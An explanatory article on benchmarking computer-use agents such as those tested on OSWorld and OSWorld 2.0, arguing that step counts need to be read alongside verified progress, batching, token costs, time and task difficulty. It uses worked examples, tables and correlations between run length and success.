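# Measuring computer-use agents by progress per action instead of step count

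## How computer-use agents are tested and why steps are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Given an instruction, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF, the agent works from pictures of the desktop. It clicks on a menu, checks the result, and continues until it marks the job as finished or something stops it. Such agents are appealing because they need no special connection to each program. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced one of the early commercial agents, made this the selling point, since a model that can handle buttons, menus and text fields can work in software that offers no interface for other programs.

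Researchers test computer-use agents by giving them tasks on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and checking what they have done by the end. Besides the score, evaluations often report how many steps the agent took, which every run provides without extra measurement. Depending on what else happened in the run, the step count may reflect stamina, efficiency or neither.

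### The loop

A computer-use agent has two parts. One is a model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The other is the harness, the software around the model that passes it screenshots and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, is explicit that the model never connects to the computer directly. Claude names an operation, for instance a left click at a certain position, and the developer's own program performs it. A run goes like this:

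1. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, along with the instruction and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model works out what to do next and replies with an action: a click, a typed string, a key combination, a scroll, a wait.
3. The harness performs the action on the machine.
4. The harness captures the screen again, and the cycle restarts.

One pass through this cycle is a step. The full record of a run (what the agent saw, what it did and how the run ended) is its trajectory. In the simplest set-up, each step contains one action. Many current agents can also batch actions, issuing several in a row without looking at the screen in between, so "100 steps" may mean 100 actions or several hundred.

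*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark central to most of this history, defines the loop formally. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything on it, such as open windows, files on disk and browser cookies. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, typically a screenshot, and issues an action $a_t$. The computer then moves to a new state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, where $T$ describes how the software responds. A screenshot often omits parts of $s_t$, such as whether a file has been saved to disk or what a hidden window contains, so a careful agent spends some of its steps only on looking.

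On OSWorld, the agent can end a run with a DONE action, which marks the task as finished, or a FAIL action, which marks it as impossible. Otherwise, the evaluator ends the run when it reaches the step budget, the maximum number of steps allowed. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also counts environment failures, such as an application crash, among the ways a run can end. Anthropic's sample program has no DONE action. Its loop stops when Claude replies without requesting another operation or when the loop reaches its iteration limit. In all these versions, the agent's signal that it has finished doesn't establish that the work is correct, so something outside the agent has to check the result.

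### Scoring a run

A benchmark task needs an initial state, an instruction and a verifier. The initial state is a stored copy of a virtual machine plus some preparation, such as downloading files or opening a spreadsheet, so that every agent starts from the same desktop. Xie and colleagues often start tasks partway through someone's work, with programs already open, because people tend to want help at that point.

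The verifier is a script that runs after the agent has stopped. It extracts the relevant part of the final state, such as the edited file or the browser's cookies, and compares it with what the instruction called for. These scripts are laborious to write. The 369 tasks in the first OSWorld needed 134 different evaluation functions, and a graduate student took about two hours to write and examine the evaluation for a single task.

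The research group Epoch AI notes in its review of OSWorld that the verifier does not score how an agent reaches the target state. An agent that gets there by an odd series of actions receives the same score as one that does so directly. This is sensible because most office tasks have many correct solutions, but it leaves the step count as one of the few figures in a results table that reflect how the agent did the task.

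A small invented task will make the scoring concrete. The desktop shows a spreadsheet of expenses, and the instruction reads: total the March expenses and save the file, export the sheet to the Reports folder as march.pdf, and email the PDF to Dana with the subject "March expenses". The work divides into five checkpoints, each of which a script can verify separately:

- the saved spreadsheet has the correct total under the amounts;
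- the Reports folder contains a file with the name march.pdf;
- that PDF shows the total;
- the mail program's Sent folder contains a message to Dana with the right subject;
- the message has the PDF attached.

Suppose the agent does everything except attach the file. It has met four checkpoints of five, so its partial score is 0.8. Where some checkpoints matter more than others, the benchmark gives them weights, and the formula becomes

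partial score = total weight of the checkpoints met ÷ total weight of all checkpoints.

The completion rate is stricter. It is the share of tasks on which the agent met every checkpoint, so a run in which the agent only forgot an attachment counts the same as one in which it did nothing.

Completion rate and average partial score can rank agents in opposite orders. On ten tasks like this one, an agent that finishes four perfectly and makes no progress on the other six scores 40% on both measures. An agent that omits the attachment every time has a completion rate of zero and an average partial score of 80%. The second agent is probably better for someone who plans to check the work and finish it by hand, but it is useless for someone who wants to delegate the whole job.

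The first OSWorld's scoring function could return a fraction, but people mainly used the benchmark as a pass-or-fail test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), its much harder successor, argues that pass-or-fail scoring is fine for short tasks but too coarse for long ones, because an agent that does most of the work and misses a last check gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. The new benchmark therefore has about 27 weighted checkpoints per task, and its verifier checks the final state against all of them, in no required order. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, charts the completion rate, which it calls "binary accuracy", and lists the partial score alongside it in its data.

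Of the original 369 tasks, 30 are deliberately impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that the program does not have. The correct response to these tasks is to issue FAIL, so a very short run can earn full marks.

### From 15 steps to several hundred

Step counts first appeared in results tables as a limit on each run. In their 2024 experiments, Xie and colleagues stopped every run after 15 steps, which they chose heuristically as "enough for most tasks". Epoch AI gives six as the median number of elementary actions that an OSWorld task requires. But about 12% of the tasks require more than 20, so an agent taking one action per step could not have finished them within the limit.

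Developers soon raised the step limit. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* described raising it from 15 to 50 to give Claude more opportunities to navigate and complete the tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gave 200 as the default limit. The company's announcement plotted success against the number of steps allowed and noted that performance improved as the limit rose. In June, *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared 16 agents from the public leaderboard and listed each one's limit, which was 15 for older agents and 50 or 100 for newer ones. In July, XLANG Lab, which built OSWorld, released a repaired edition of the benchmark. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) tested models under several limits and found that the score of OpenAI's o3 depended drastically on the limit.

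By then an OSWorld score meant little without its step budget, and the two are still reported together. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, has a column for maximum steps, which lists 100 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These figures are upper limits, though readers easily mistake them for run lengths. An agent with a budget of 100 may have taken only 12 steps.

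The other long-standing reason for counting steps is cost. Each step requires at least one call to the model, and OpenAI's current guide warns developers that every request can incur charges for input and output text, with screenshots also counted as input. One of the guide's sample programs raises an error if the agent is still working at its twentieth response. Anthropic describes the limit in its own sample program as a safeguard against endless loops that would run up an unexpected bill. These limits were designed to control spending rather than to measure an agent's ability.

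More recently, step counts have been used to show how long an agent can keep working. *OSWorld 2.0* puts the average on the first OSWorld at about 30 steps per task. No agent could have averaged that many under the original 15-step limit, so the figure must come from later runs with bigger budgets. On the new benchmark, with a 500-step budget and one action per step, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318.4 steps per task and the Chinese company MiniMax's M3 averaged 326.7. Other agents took far fewer steps on the same tasks. The time a skilled person needs for a task grew even more than these step counts, from roughly two minutes on the first OSWorld to a median of about 1.6 hours.

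### What a high or low count can mean

A run of "more than 300 steps" is not necessarily an achievement. Four invented runs of the expenses task, each with a budget of 100 steps, illustrate why.

| Run | Steps | How it ended | Checkpoints met | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | agent declared it done | 5 of 5 | went straight through the task |
| B | 6 | agent declared it done | 1 of 5 | totalled the column, saved, and stopped |
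| C | 58 | agent declared it done | 5 of 5 | the export failed twice; the agent found another way and went on |
| D | 100 | budget ran out | 1 of 5 | totalled the column, saved, then clicked a disabled export button until the end |

Run D ranks first if more steps are better, and run B ranks first if fewer are better, but each completed one-fifth of the task.

A high step count may reflect endurance, with the agent keeping to its goal over a long stretch and getting past obstacles, as in C. *OSWorld 2.0* favors this kind of explanation for its own long runs. It points out that a weaker Claude model takes far fewer steps on MyPCBench, another recent benchmark, than the stronger Opus 4.7 takes on OSWorld 2.0, and concludes that the workflows demand the extra steps. This is a convincing explanation of why the averages rose between benchmarks, and the human times support it. It doesn't explain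 why one agent takes 300 steps and another takes 150 on the *same* task. There the extra steps may well be floundering, as in D. Xie and colleagues noted in 2024 that agents tended to repeat the same actions.

Low counts are just as ambiguous. An agent may take few steps because it knows the software or because it quit early. *OS-Symphony* (2026) reports that its agent often ended tasks prematurely and with high confidence, leaving most of its allowed steps unused. To guard against early stopping, *Surfer 2* (2025) set a minimum of 15 steps on OSWorld as well as a maximum of 100. This minimum makes the count even harder to interpret, because a competent agent could finish the median task in six actions and would then have to take extra steps to reach 15.

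The number of checkpoints each agent met distinguishes A from B and C from D, but it doesn't capture every difference between the agents. A and C both finished, but C took about five times as many steps, which might reflect a fault in the software or clumsiness in the agent. B and D made equal progress, but B wasted almost no steps, while D took 94 further steps without gaining a checkpoint. The evaluator has to find out how much verified progress an agent made for the steps it took, and whether it stopped when further work would no longer have been worthwhile.

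## Choose what to count: model calls, actions, tokens, time or money

Dividing progress by steps only makes sense if a step is the same thing for every agent, and often it isn't. In the expenses task, suppose the export dialog is open and the agent has to click the file-name field, type "march.pdf" and press Enter. One agent sends all three actions together and then looks at the screen. Another looks after each action. Both have performed three actions, but the first has taken one step and the second has taken three.

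An evaluator can count six things:

- Actions, the single operations on the computer. Both agents used three. A typed string usually counts as one action however long it is.
- Steps, the rounds of observing and acting, which some papers call turns or batches. Here the counts are one and three.
- Model calls, each of which produces one response. Most steps need one call, but a response can also contain several batches of actions, or none.
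- Tokens, the small units of text or image that a model reads and writes. The second agent reads two more screenshots than the first, and on each call it also rereads the history of the run.
- Time, from the moment the agent receives the instruction to the end of the run.
- Money, which is mostly the price of the tokens.

The definition of a step varies between benchmarks. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) count each model turn as one step in *HealthAdminBench*, a test of hospital paperwork, regardless of what the turn contains. They note that GPT-5.4 has a lower step count because it often puts several actions in one turn. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) defines a step as one interaction in which the agent observes the screen and generates an action.

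*OSWorld 2.0* reports steps separately from tool calls (the model's individual requests to the computer). With one call per step, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps per task. When it could make several calls in one step, it averaged 103 steps and 481.8 calls. Batching nearly halved the number of steps but more than doubled the number of calls, so whether it appears to reduce the work depends on which is counted.

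### Counting under equal conditions

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) introduces a test platform that records these units separately. Step counts and times from different laboratories are hard to compare because each laboratory has its own virtual machines, waiting times and software between model and desktop. The platform runs every agent on the same machine set-up at one cloud provider, with the same screen size and the same set of mouse, keyboard and wait actions. The clock starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so the time excludes preparing the machine and checking the result. The cost covers only the agent's calls to the model.

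The team also checked whether the machine did what the agents asked. They sent 94 kinds of input through a common set of tools, and 11 arrived wrong. For example, a "<" came out as ">", and accented letters disappeared. One agent's harness turned a request to scroll down by five notches into a scroll up by 600. An agent then needs extra steps to undo errors it didn't cause, and in a results table those steps look like the agent's own mistakes. After the team's repairs, all 94 inputs worked.

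Running whole benchmarks is expensive, so Aggarwal and colleagues selected subsets, including 50 of the 295 OSWorld tasks that don't depend on live public websites and 52 of the 63 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. An algorithm searched for the tasks whose pattern of scores across agents best matched that of the full set. To choose the subset size, the team held out one agent at a time, selected tasks using the others, and checked how well the subset predicted the held-out agent's score on the full set. They took the smallest size that nearly preserved the ranking of agents, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 that also held with one task more or fewer.

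On OSWorld, the predicted scores were off by about two points on average and the predicted mean times by 31 seconds. The subset was selected using only scores, so a gap of a few seconds or steps between two agents on it may not hold on the full benchmark.

### The ranking depends on the unit

Four of the 56 OSWorld configurations show how much the choice of unit matters. The figures are means per task, including failed tasks. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, and the score is the mean partial score.

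| Agent | Score | Steps | Actions | Tokens written | Seconds | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 5.9 | 19.1 | 1,579 | 89.5 | $0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 14.0 | 23.8 | 1,795 | 85.9 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 16.6 | 20.0 | 1,564 | 127.1 | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3 (high, single) | 81.6% | 8.9 | 113.6 | 7,567 | 305.1 | $0.41 |

Kimi takes the second-fewest steps and Gemini takes the most. Gemini and Astra need almost the same number of actions, while Kimi needs more than five times as many as either. Opus is the fastest, and Gemini costs by far the least. Each of the first three agents ranks first on at least one measure, so someone could justify recommending any of them by choosing the measure.

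The label "single" in Kimi's row can mislead. It means one tool call per response, and that call may contain a block of code with many actions. In the "batched" version, at the same reasoning setting, Kimi used about as many steps (8.8) but only 60.2 actions. Evaluators therefore have to check what the harness sent to the computer, because the setting's name may not reveal it.

The number of model calls can also differ from the number of steps. At its xhigh reasoning setting, Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 26 responses, 70 steps and 146 actions per task. A paper could report any of these three figures as "steps".

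### What batching changes

Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of batching, so Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra (xhigh) on the same 50 tasks under two rules. The first rule let Astra send several actions at once, as it normally does. Under the second, the platform rejected any request with more than one action and blocked further actions until the agent had fetched a new screenshot.

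Limiting the agent to one action per response left its score at 91.6% but raised mean time from 127 to 183 seconds, steps from 7.1 to 16.5 and written tokens from 2,060 to 2,559. Each extra step added about six seconds. The number of actions fell from 19.9 to 16.5, perhaps because an agent that sees the result of every action needs fewer precautionary ones. An evaluator who counted only actions would therefore call the restricted agent more efficient, although its user waits 44% longer for the same score.

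Batching doesn't help every agent. With batched tool calls, Kimi at its maximum reasoning setting finished in 444 seconds instead of 606 and scored four points higher. At the high setting, it took 358 seconds instead of 305 and scored two points lower. Two points is one task out of 50, so the score differences may be noise. Still, batched steps clearly can't be converted into unbatched ones at a fixed rate.

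Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that if the first click in a batch misses, the remaining actions run on a screen the agent hasn't seen, which is one reason the benefit of batching varies. The guide recommends batching for self-contained operations, such as filling several fields in a form, and advises against it while the agent is exploring or recovering from an error.

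### Why faster screenshots can slow an agent down

The harness accounts for part of a run's duration. OSWorld's code sleeps for two seconds after each action before it takes the next screenshot, which accounts for most of the roughly 2.5 seconds between action and screenshot. *OSWorld 2.0* uses a three-second pause. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 single-action steps per task there, so the pauses alone add up to about 16 minutes per task.

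Removing the wait made tasks take longer in a test by Aggarwal and colleagues. They built a fast input-output system that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds, and compared it with the normal one by running Astra (low) five times on each. The machine's own processing fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but steps rose from 5.9 to 8.2 and total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The score barely changed.

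Programs need a moment to redraw. With the old two-second pause, a menu has usually opened by the time the harness captures the screen. Without the pause, the agent may receive a screenshot from before its action took effect, and it then has to look again, wait or repeat the action. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog, but the dialog was missing from the screenshot. The agent took no further action and requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog. It had spent longer thinking about the missing dialog than the old pause would have taken. The team estimates that a wait of a tenth of a second would have been enough.

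This platform doesn't count a request for only a screenshot as a step, so the rise from 5.9 to 8.2 steps leaves out some of the extra screenshots. The mean cost per task reflects more of them, and it rose from $0.53 to $0.91 even though the agent wrote fewer tokens.

### Why steps differ in price

A bill can rise while the model writes less because the model also has to read. It keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the instruction and the history of the run every time. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, studied agents that write code and search documents, but their formula for the cost of one call applies equally to computer use:

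$$C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O$$

$R$ is the number of tokens the model reads from a cache of history that the provider has stored from earlier calls. $W$ is the number of new tokens the provider adds to the cache, $U$ is the number of new tokens it reads without storing, and $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes. Each $p$ is the matching price. For Claude Opus 5.5, the team paid $0.22 per million tokens for cached reading, $5.50 for adding to the cache, $4.40 for uncached reading and $22 for writing.

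Cached tokens are cheap to read, but they are billed again on every call. Suppose the instructions take up 5,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000 more, most of them for the screenshot (Anthropic estimates 1,000 to 1,800 per screenshot), and the model writes 200 tokens per step. At the tenth step, the model rereads 23,000 old tokens and the call costs about 2 cents. At the hundredth, it rereads 203,000 and the call costs about 6 cents, even if the agent only clicks OK. Without a cache, the same two calls would cost about 11 and 91 cents.

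Over a run of $n$ steps that each add $d$ tokens, the model rereads roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}dn^2$ tokens, so doubling the length of a run can almost quadruple the reading. Park and colleagues observed this roughly quadratic growth in real sessions. Cached reading made up 13% to 30% of the cost in the shortest sessions and 53% to 73% in the longest.

The growth isn't always smooth, because many harnesses delete old screenshots. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* treats the number of past screenshots as a setting, from none to eight, and notes that a longer history inevitably uses more tokens. But the cache only works while the beginning of the history stays the same, so the next call after a deletion is billed at the higher rate for everything that follows the change. Anthropic therefore suggests deleting screenshots in blocks of 25 instead of one at a time. Some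 providers also charge more for very long inputs. For the GPT-6 models in Park and colleagues' price list, the input price doubles once the input passes 272,000 tokens.

The amount of reasoning per step also varies. Recent Claude models can decide how long to think for each request, so a routine click and a recovery from an unexpected dialog may use very different numbers of tokens in the same run. With batched calls, Kimi K3 averaged about 325 tokens per step at low effort and about 890 at maximum effort. Steps also differ in duration. *OSWorld-Gold*, an earlier version of OSWorld-Human, reports that late steps can take three times as long as early ones.

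Many tables, including the one above, list only the tokens a model wrote, which are a small part of the total. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on tasks involving first-person video, reports both tokens read and tokens written. One agent it tested, Terra, read about 126,000 tokens per task and wrote 263. In the same benchmark, fewer steps didn't always mean less time. DeepSeek's agent took 9.4 steps per task and Doubao's took 6.9, but DeepSeek's finished in less than half the time.

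### Which unit for which purpose

For someone waiting for the result, time is the right unit. However, it depends on both the agent's habits and the speed of the provider's servers, which can change from month to month. In the table above, Opus finishes 3.6 seconds ahead of Astra, but Astra was faster when Aggarwal and colleagues recalculated the times as if every model wrote 100 tokens per second. When two evaluations used different machines, steps can reasonably stand in for time if the agents batch to a similar degree.

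Budgets are set in money, but a dollar cost goes out of date as soon as the provider changes its rates. Token counts last longer because they can be repriced at the new rates. This only works if the report counts cached input, new input and output tokens separately, since an output token may cost a hundred times as much as a cached one.

Actions are the best unit for comparing an agent's route through the software with a person's, because batching doesn't change what counts as an action. They work less well when one agent clicks and another types commands, since a command that counts as one action can rename a hundred files. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies 78% of GPT-5.5's activity as work through code, programming interfaces or files, against about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the two models' action counts measure rather different things.

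Exposure to a changing screen is harder to measure. *OSWorld 2.0* argues for counting steps because the interface can change between the agent's look and its action at each one. That is true, but an agent that batches heavily takes few steps and spends much of the run acting without a fresh look at the screen. Subtracting steps from actions gives a rough count of these unchecked actions, which is about 3 per task for Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) and about 105 for Kimi K3 (high, single). On a desktop where pop-ups appear or messages arrive, Kimi K3 is taking a much greater risk, though it takes only about half as many steps.

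### What to log

Few evaluators know at the outset every comparison they will later want to make, so it is safer to record the raw events than to settle on one unit. *AgentCompass* (2026), a general evaluation system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, stores each run's tool calls, the feedback from the environment, token use, delays, the reason the run stopped and the exact configuration. For computer use, the log should contain:

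- for each model call, the times of the request and the response, and the tokens in each of the four price classes, with reasoning tokens separate if the provider reports them;
- for each step, the actions in order, exactly as the harness sent them, with start and end times and any waits the agent asked for;
- for each screenshot, the time of capture and whether the agent requested it or the harness took it automatically;
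- for each run, the reason it ended, along with the checkpoints met;
- for the whole evaluation, the versions of the model and harness, the reasoning setting, the rule on batching, the built-in pause after each action, the number of screenshots the harness keeps, the step budget and what it counts as a step, and the price list with its date.

An evaluator can derive every unit in this section from such a log, including ones that the original report left out, but can't recover the number of actions from a bare total of 100 steps. Gaps in the accounting can also prevent a study from making its most interesting comparison. The two agents that completed the most tasks in Bedi and colleagues' study were built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own computer-use tools. The study had to leave both out of its cost chart because the harnesses recorded costs inconsistently.

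## Check whether longer runs mean more capable agents

A long run can be a sign of a capable agent, since an agent that loses its place after 20 steps can't do a job that needs 200. If longer runs generally meant more capable agents, the agents that take the most steps on a benchmark would also tend to finish the most tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* makes this easy to check because its June 2026 results list both steps and scores for models working on the same 108 tasks with the same 500-step limit.

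| Model | Tool calls allowed per step | Completion rate | Partial score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | 326.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179.3 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | 173.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
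| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95.2 |

Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax M3 each completed five of the 108 tasks (4.6%), and their partial scores differ by 0.2 points, but MiniMax took 147 more steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8, limited to one call per step, took only 11 more than Kimi and completed 20 tasks.

Some of MiniMax's extra steps probably came from switching back and forth between writing code and working through the interface. The paper's analysis of agent behavior classes 24% of MiniMax's activity as this kind of churn, the highest share of any model analyzed. MiniMax also scored zero on 45% of its runs.

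A correlation coefficient summarizes the relationship across the six models that made one call per step. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that completion neither rises nor falls consistently with steps. With $x_i$ for a model's steps and $y_i$ for its completion rate, the formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The averages are 240.3 steps and 8.8%. Opus 4.8 took 49.8 fewer steps than average and completed 9.7 points more, so it contributes −484 to the sum on top. In the order of the table, the six contributions are −484, 400, −6, −362, 255 and 400, which add up to 203. The sums of squares underneath are 24,397 for steps and 191.6 for completion, so

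$$r = \frac{203}{\sqrt{24{,}397 \times 191.6}} \approx 0.09$$

That is close to no relationship, but six points describe only these six models. Without Opus 4.8 the coefficient rises to 0.60, and without Opus 4.7 it drops to −0.17. The models also ran under different conditions. The Claude models used their highest reasoning setting, while Qwen had reasoning turned off. The Claude models also issued named operations through Anthropic's own tool, while the others wrote short pieces of code, which can contain several operations.

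A newer, larger set of results shows much the same pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 21 configurations on 52 of the benchmark's tasks, and the correlation between steps and mean partial score, calculated from their tables, is 0.10. Five of the configurations are one model at different reasoning settings, so the 21 points aren't independent. The agents also batch actions to different degrees. The individual cases are more informative than the coefficient. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 68.2% in 43 steps per task, while GLM-5V Turbo with reasoning on scored 1.5% in 48. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort took 237 steps and scored 39.1%.

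Scores have risen a lot since June. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with a partial score of 77.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 with 70.6%. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks. This is about twice the best rate in June, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

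Neither table lists how many steps the agents took. Steel.dev reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task under simulated delays, but a single time can't show whether better agents have longer runs.

### Failed runs tend to be longer

A model's average step count combines successful and failed runs. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* separates them for several small models, as part of studying when a small model should call in a larger one. Failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for EvoCUA-8B, and 2.5 times as many for Qwen3-VL-8B. On OSWorld, EvoCUA averaged 30.9 steps and solved 43.3% of the tasks. If the 2.8 ratio comes from those same runs, successful runs averaged about 15 steps and failed runs about 43.

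The failed runs also repeated actions far more often, which suggests that the agents were stuck. But a sizable fraction ended with the agent declaring the task done. In these runs the agent had drifted from the goal, for instance by changing the wrong setting, and then carried on sensibly from there, which can happen in a short run too.

Failed runs are longer partly because of how runs end. A successful run normally stops when the agent finishes the task, but a stuck agent may continue until the budget runs out. Run D in the expenses example took 100 steps because the evaluator allowed 100, and it would probably have taken 500 under a budget of 500. The average length of failed runs therefore depends partly on the budget the evaluator sets.

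The same study shows that improving an agent can make its runs shorter or longer. With Kimi K2.5 as the larger model on call, EvoCUA's success rate on OSWorld rose from 43.3% to 58.2% and its average run fell from 30.9 steps to 25.2. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on replica websites, having GPT-5.2 on call raised the success rate of OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b from 37.6% to 57.8%, but its average run grew from 8.1 steps to 10.3.

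Failed runs are longer in programming too. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the logs of three coding agents on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, two editions of a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from open-source projects. The paper counts a thought, an action and the action's result as separate steps, so its steps are smaller than those in computer-use papers.

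| Agent | Edition | Steps per success | Steps per failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | +31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | +82.5% |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | +12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | +18.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | +56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | +50.7% |

For each agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But SWE-agent's successful runs were longer than OpenHands's failed runs, and SWE-agent fixed more bugs, 170 against 124 on Lite and 333 against 265 on Verified. This doesn't show that longer runs helped SWE-agent fix more bugs, because the two agents also used different models.

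The averages are a poor guide to any single run. SWE-agent's longest run on Lite succeeded after 537 steps, while its longest failure took 351. On Verified, the figures were 447 and 377. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping early could save computation on doomed attempts, and on average they are probably right, but a cut-off at 400 steps would have stopped only SWE-agent runs that went on to fix the bug. The failures were not a complete waste either. Depending on the agent and the edition, between 59% and 81% of the failed fixes changed all the files that the real fix had changed.

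### Hard tasks can produce the whole difference

Neither study compares successes and failures on tasks of equal difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps, and agents fail at them more often. Failed runs may therefore be longer only because more of them come from hard tasks, a problem called confounding. In the invented example below, an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones.

| Tasks | Successes | Steps per success | Failures | Steps per failure |
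|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard | 20 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| All | 110 | 19.1 | 90 | 45.3 |

On easy tasks the failures are shorter than the successes, and on hard tasks they are shorter too. When the evaluator pools the two groups, the failures come out more than twice as long:

- successes: (90 × 10 + 20 × 60) ÷ 110 = 19.1 steps
- failures: (10 × 8 + 80 × 50) ÷ 90 = 45.3 steps

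The reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, comes from the mix of tasks. Of the 90 failures, 80 are on hard tasks, while 90 of the 110 successes are on easy ones. If the evaluator weights easy and hard tasks equally, successes average 35 steps and failures 29.

The pooled ratio in this example is 2.4, close to the 2.5 and 2.8 for the small computer-use models. This similarity doesn't show that difficulty explains those models' results, since the repeated actions are separate evidence that the agents got stuck. But an evaluator can't tell from the ratios alone how much of the extra length comes from getting stuck and how much from harder tasks.

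Sorting tasks into easy and hard is only a rough remedy, because tasks within each group still differ. A stricter one is to run each task several times and compare its successful and failed runs. This takes many runs if the agent is consistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks, it got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six. The 250 runs therefore produced only two tasks with both outcomes. The comparison needs tasks near the limit of the agent's ability.

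The repeated runs also show how much step counts vary by chance. On a typical task, the longest of the five runs took one step more than the shortest. But on a spreadsheet task to clean up movie titles, Astra took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 steps and got full credit each time. In the seven-step run, it entered formulas for successive rows separately and went back to a paste dialog. In the two-step run, it selected the whole column range, filled it with one formula and saved. Since the same agent can take more than three times as many steps in one successful run as in another, a difference of a few steps on one task is weak evidence about how two agents compare.

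### Changing only how much the agent reasons

Models differ in too many ways for a clean test, so it helps to change one thing about a single agent. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview at three reasoning settings, with the same harness and 50 OSWorld tasks. They did the same with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld and their subset of OSWorld 2.0. The table gives model responses per task, followed by the mean partial score.

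| Model and benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | 56.0; 33.6% | 32.5; 57.6% | 37.9; 59.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | 18.5; 91.6% | 29.1; 91.6% | 39.1; 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld 2.0 | 128.8; 35.3% | 169.7; 59.9% | 218.5; 60.2% |

The older model scored 24 points higher at medium effort than at low effort, with 42% fewer responses. At low effort, it often repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it. At medium effort, it wrote 2.6 times as many tokens, but the average task took 268 seconds instead of 492 and cost $0.59 instead of $1.40.

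The paper's tables show that the 56.0 and 32.5 "steps" in its discussion are model responses, some of which contained no action. If we count only rounds with at least one action, the drop is smaller, from 39.5 to 28.3.

The more capable version of the agent had shorter runs here, but that isn't always the case. On OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash also gained almost 25 points between low and medium effort, while its runs grew by about a third. High effort then added another 49 responses per task but barely raised the score. On the shorter OSWorld tasks, the number of responses doubled between low and high effort, and the score fell by four points, equivalent to two tasks.

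Aggarwal and colleagues also looked separately at the tasks that a model completed at every effort setting, which helps show where the extra steps went. Gemini 3.8 Flash had five such tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and took 116 steps on them at low effort, 113 at medium and 191 at high. The extra steps at medium effort must therefore have gone to the other 47 tasks, where the agent's score had room to rise. At high effort, the agent also took 64% more steps than at low effort on tasks it could already finish. Five tasks are very few, and they are probably among the easier ones, but this comparison holds both the task and the outcome fixed, unlike the overall averages.

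### What a step count does describe

Step counts reflect the length of a task fairly well. Two annotators timed each task in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the paper compares those times with the agents' step counts. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, and on none of the tasks that take over two hours. The share of tasks that took agents 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% in the shorter group to 42.9% in the longer one.

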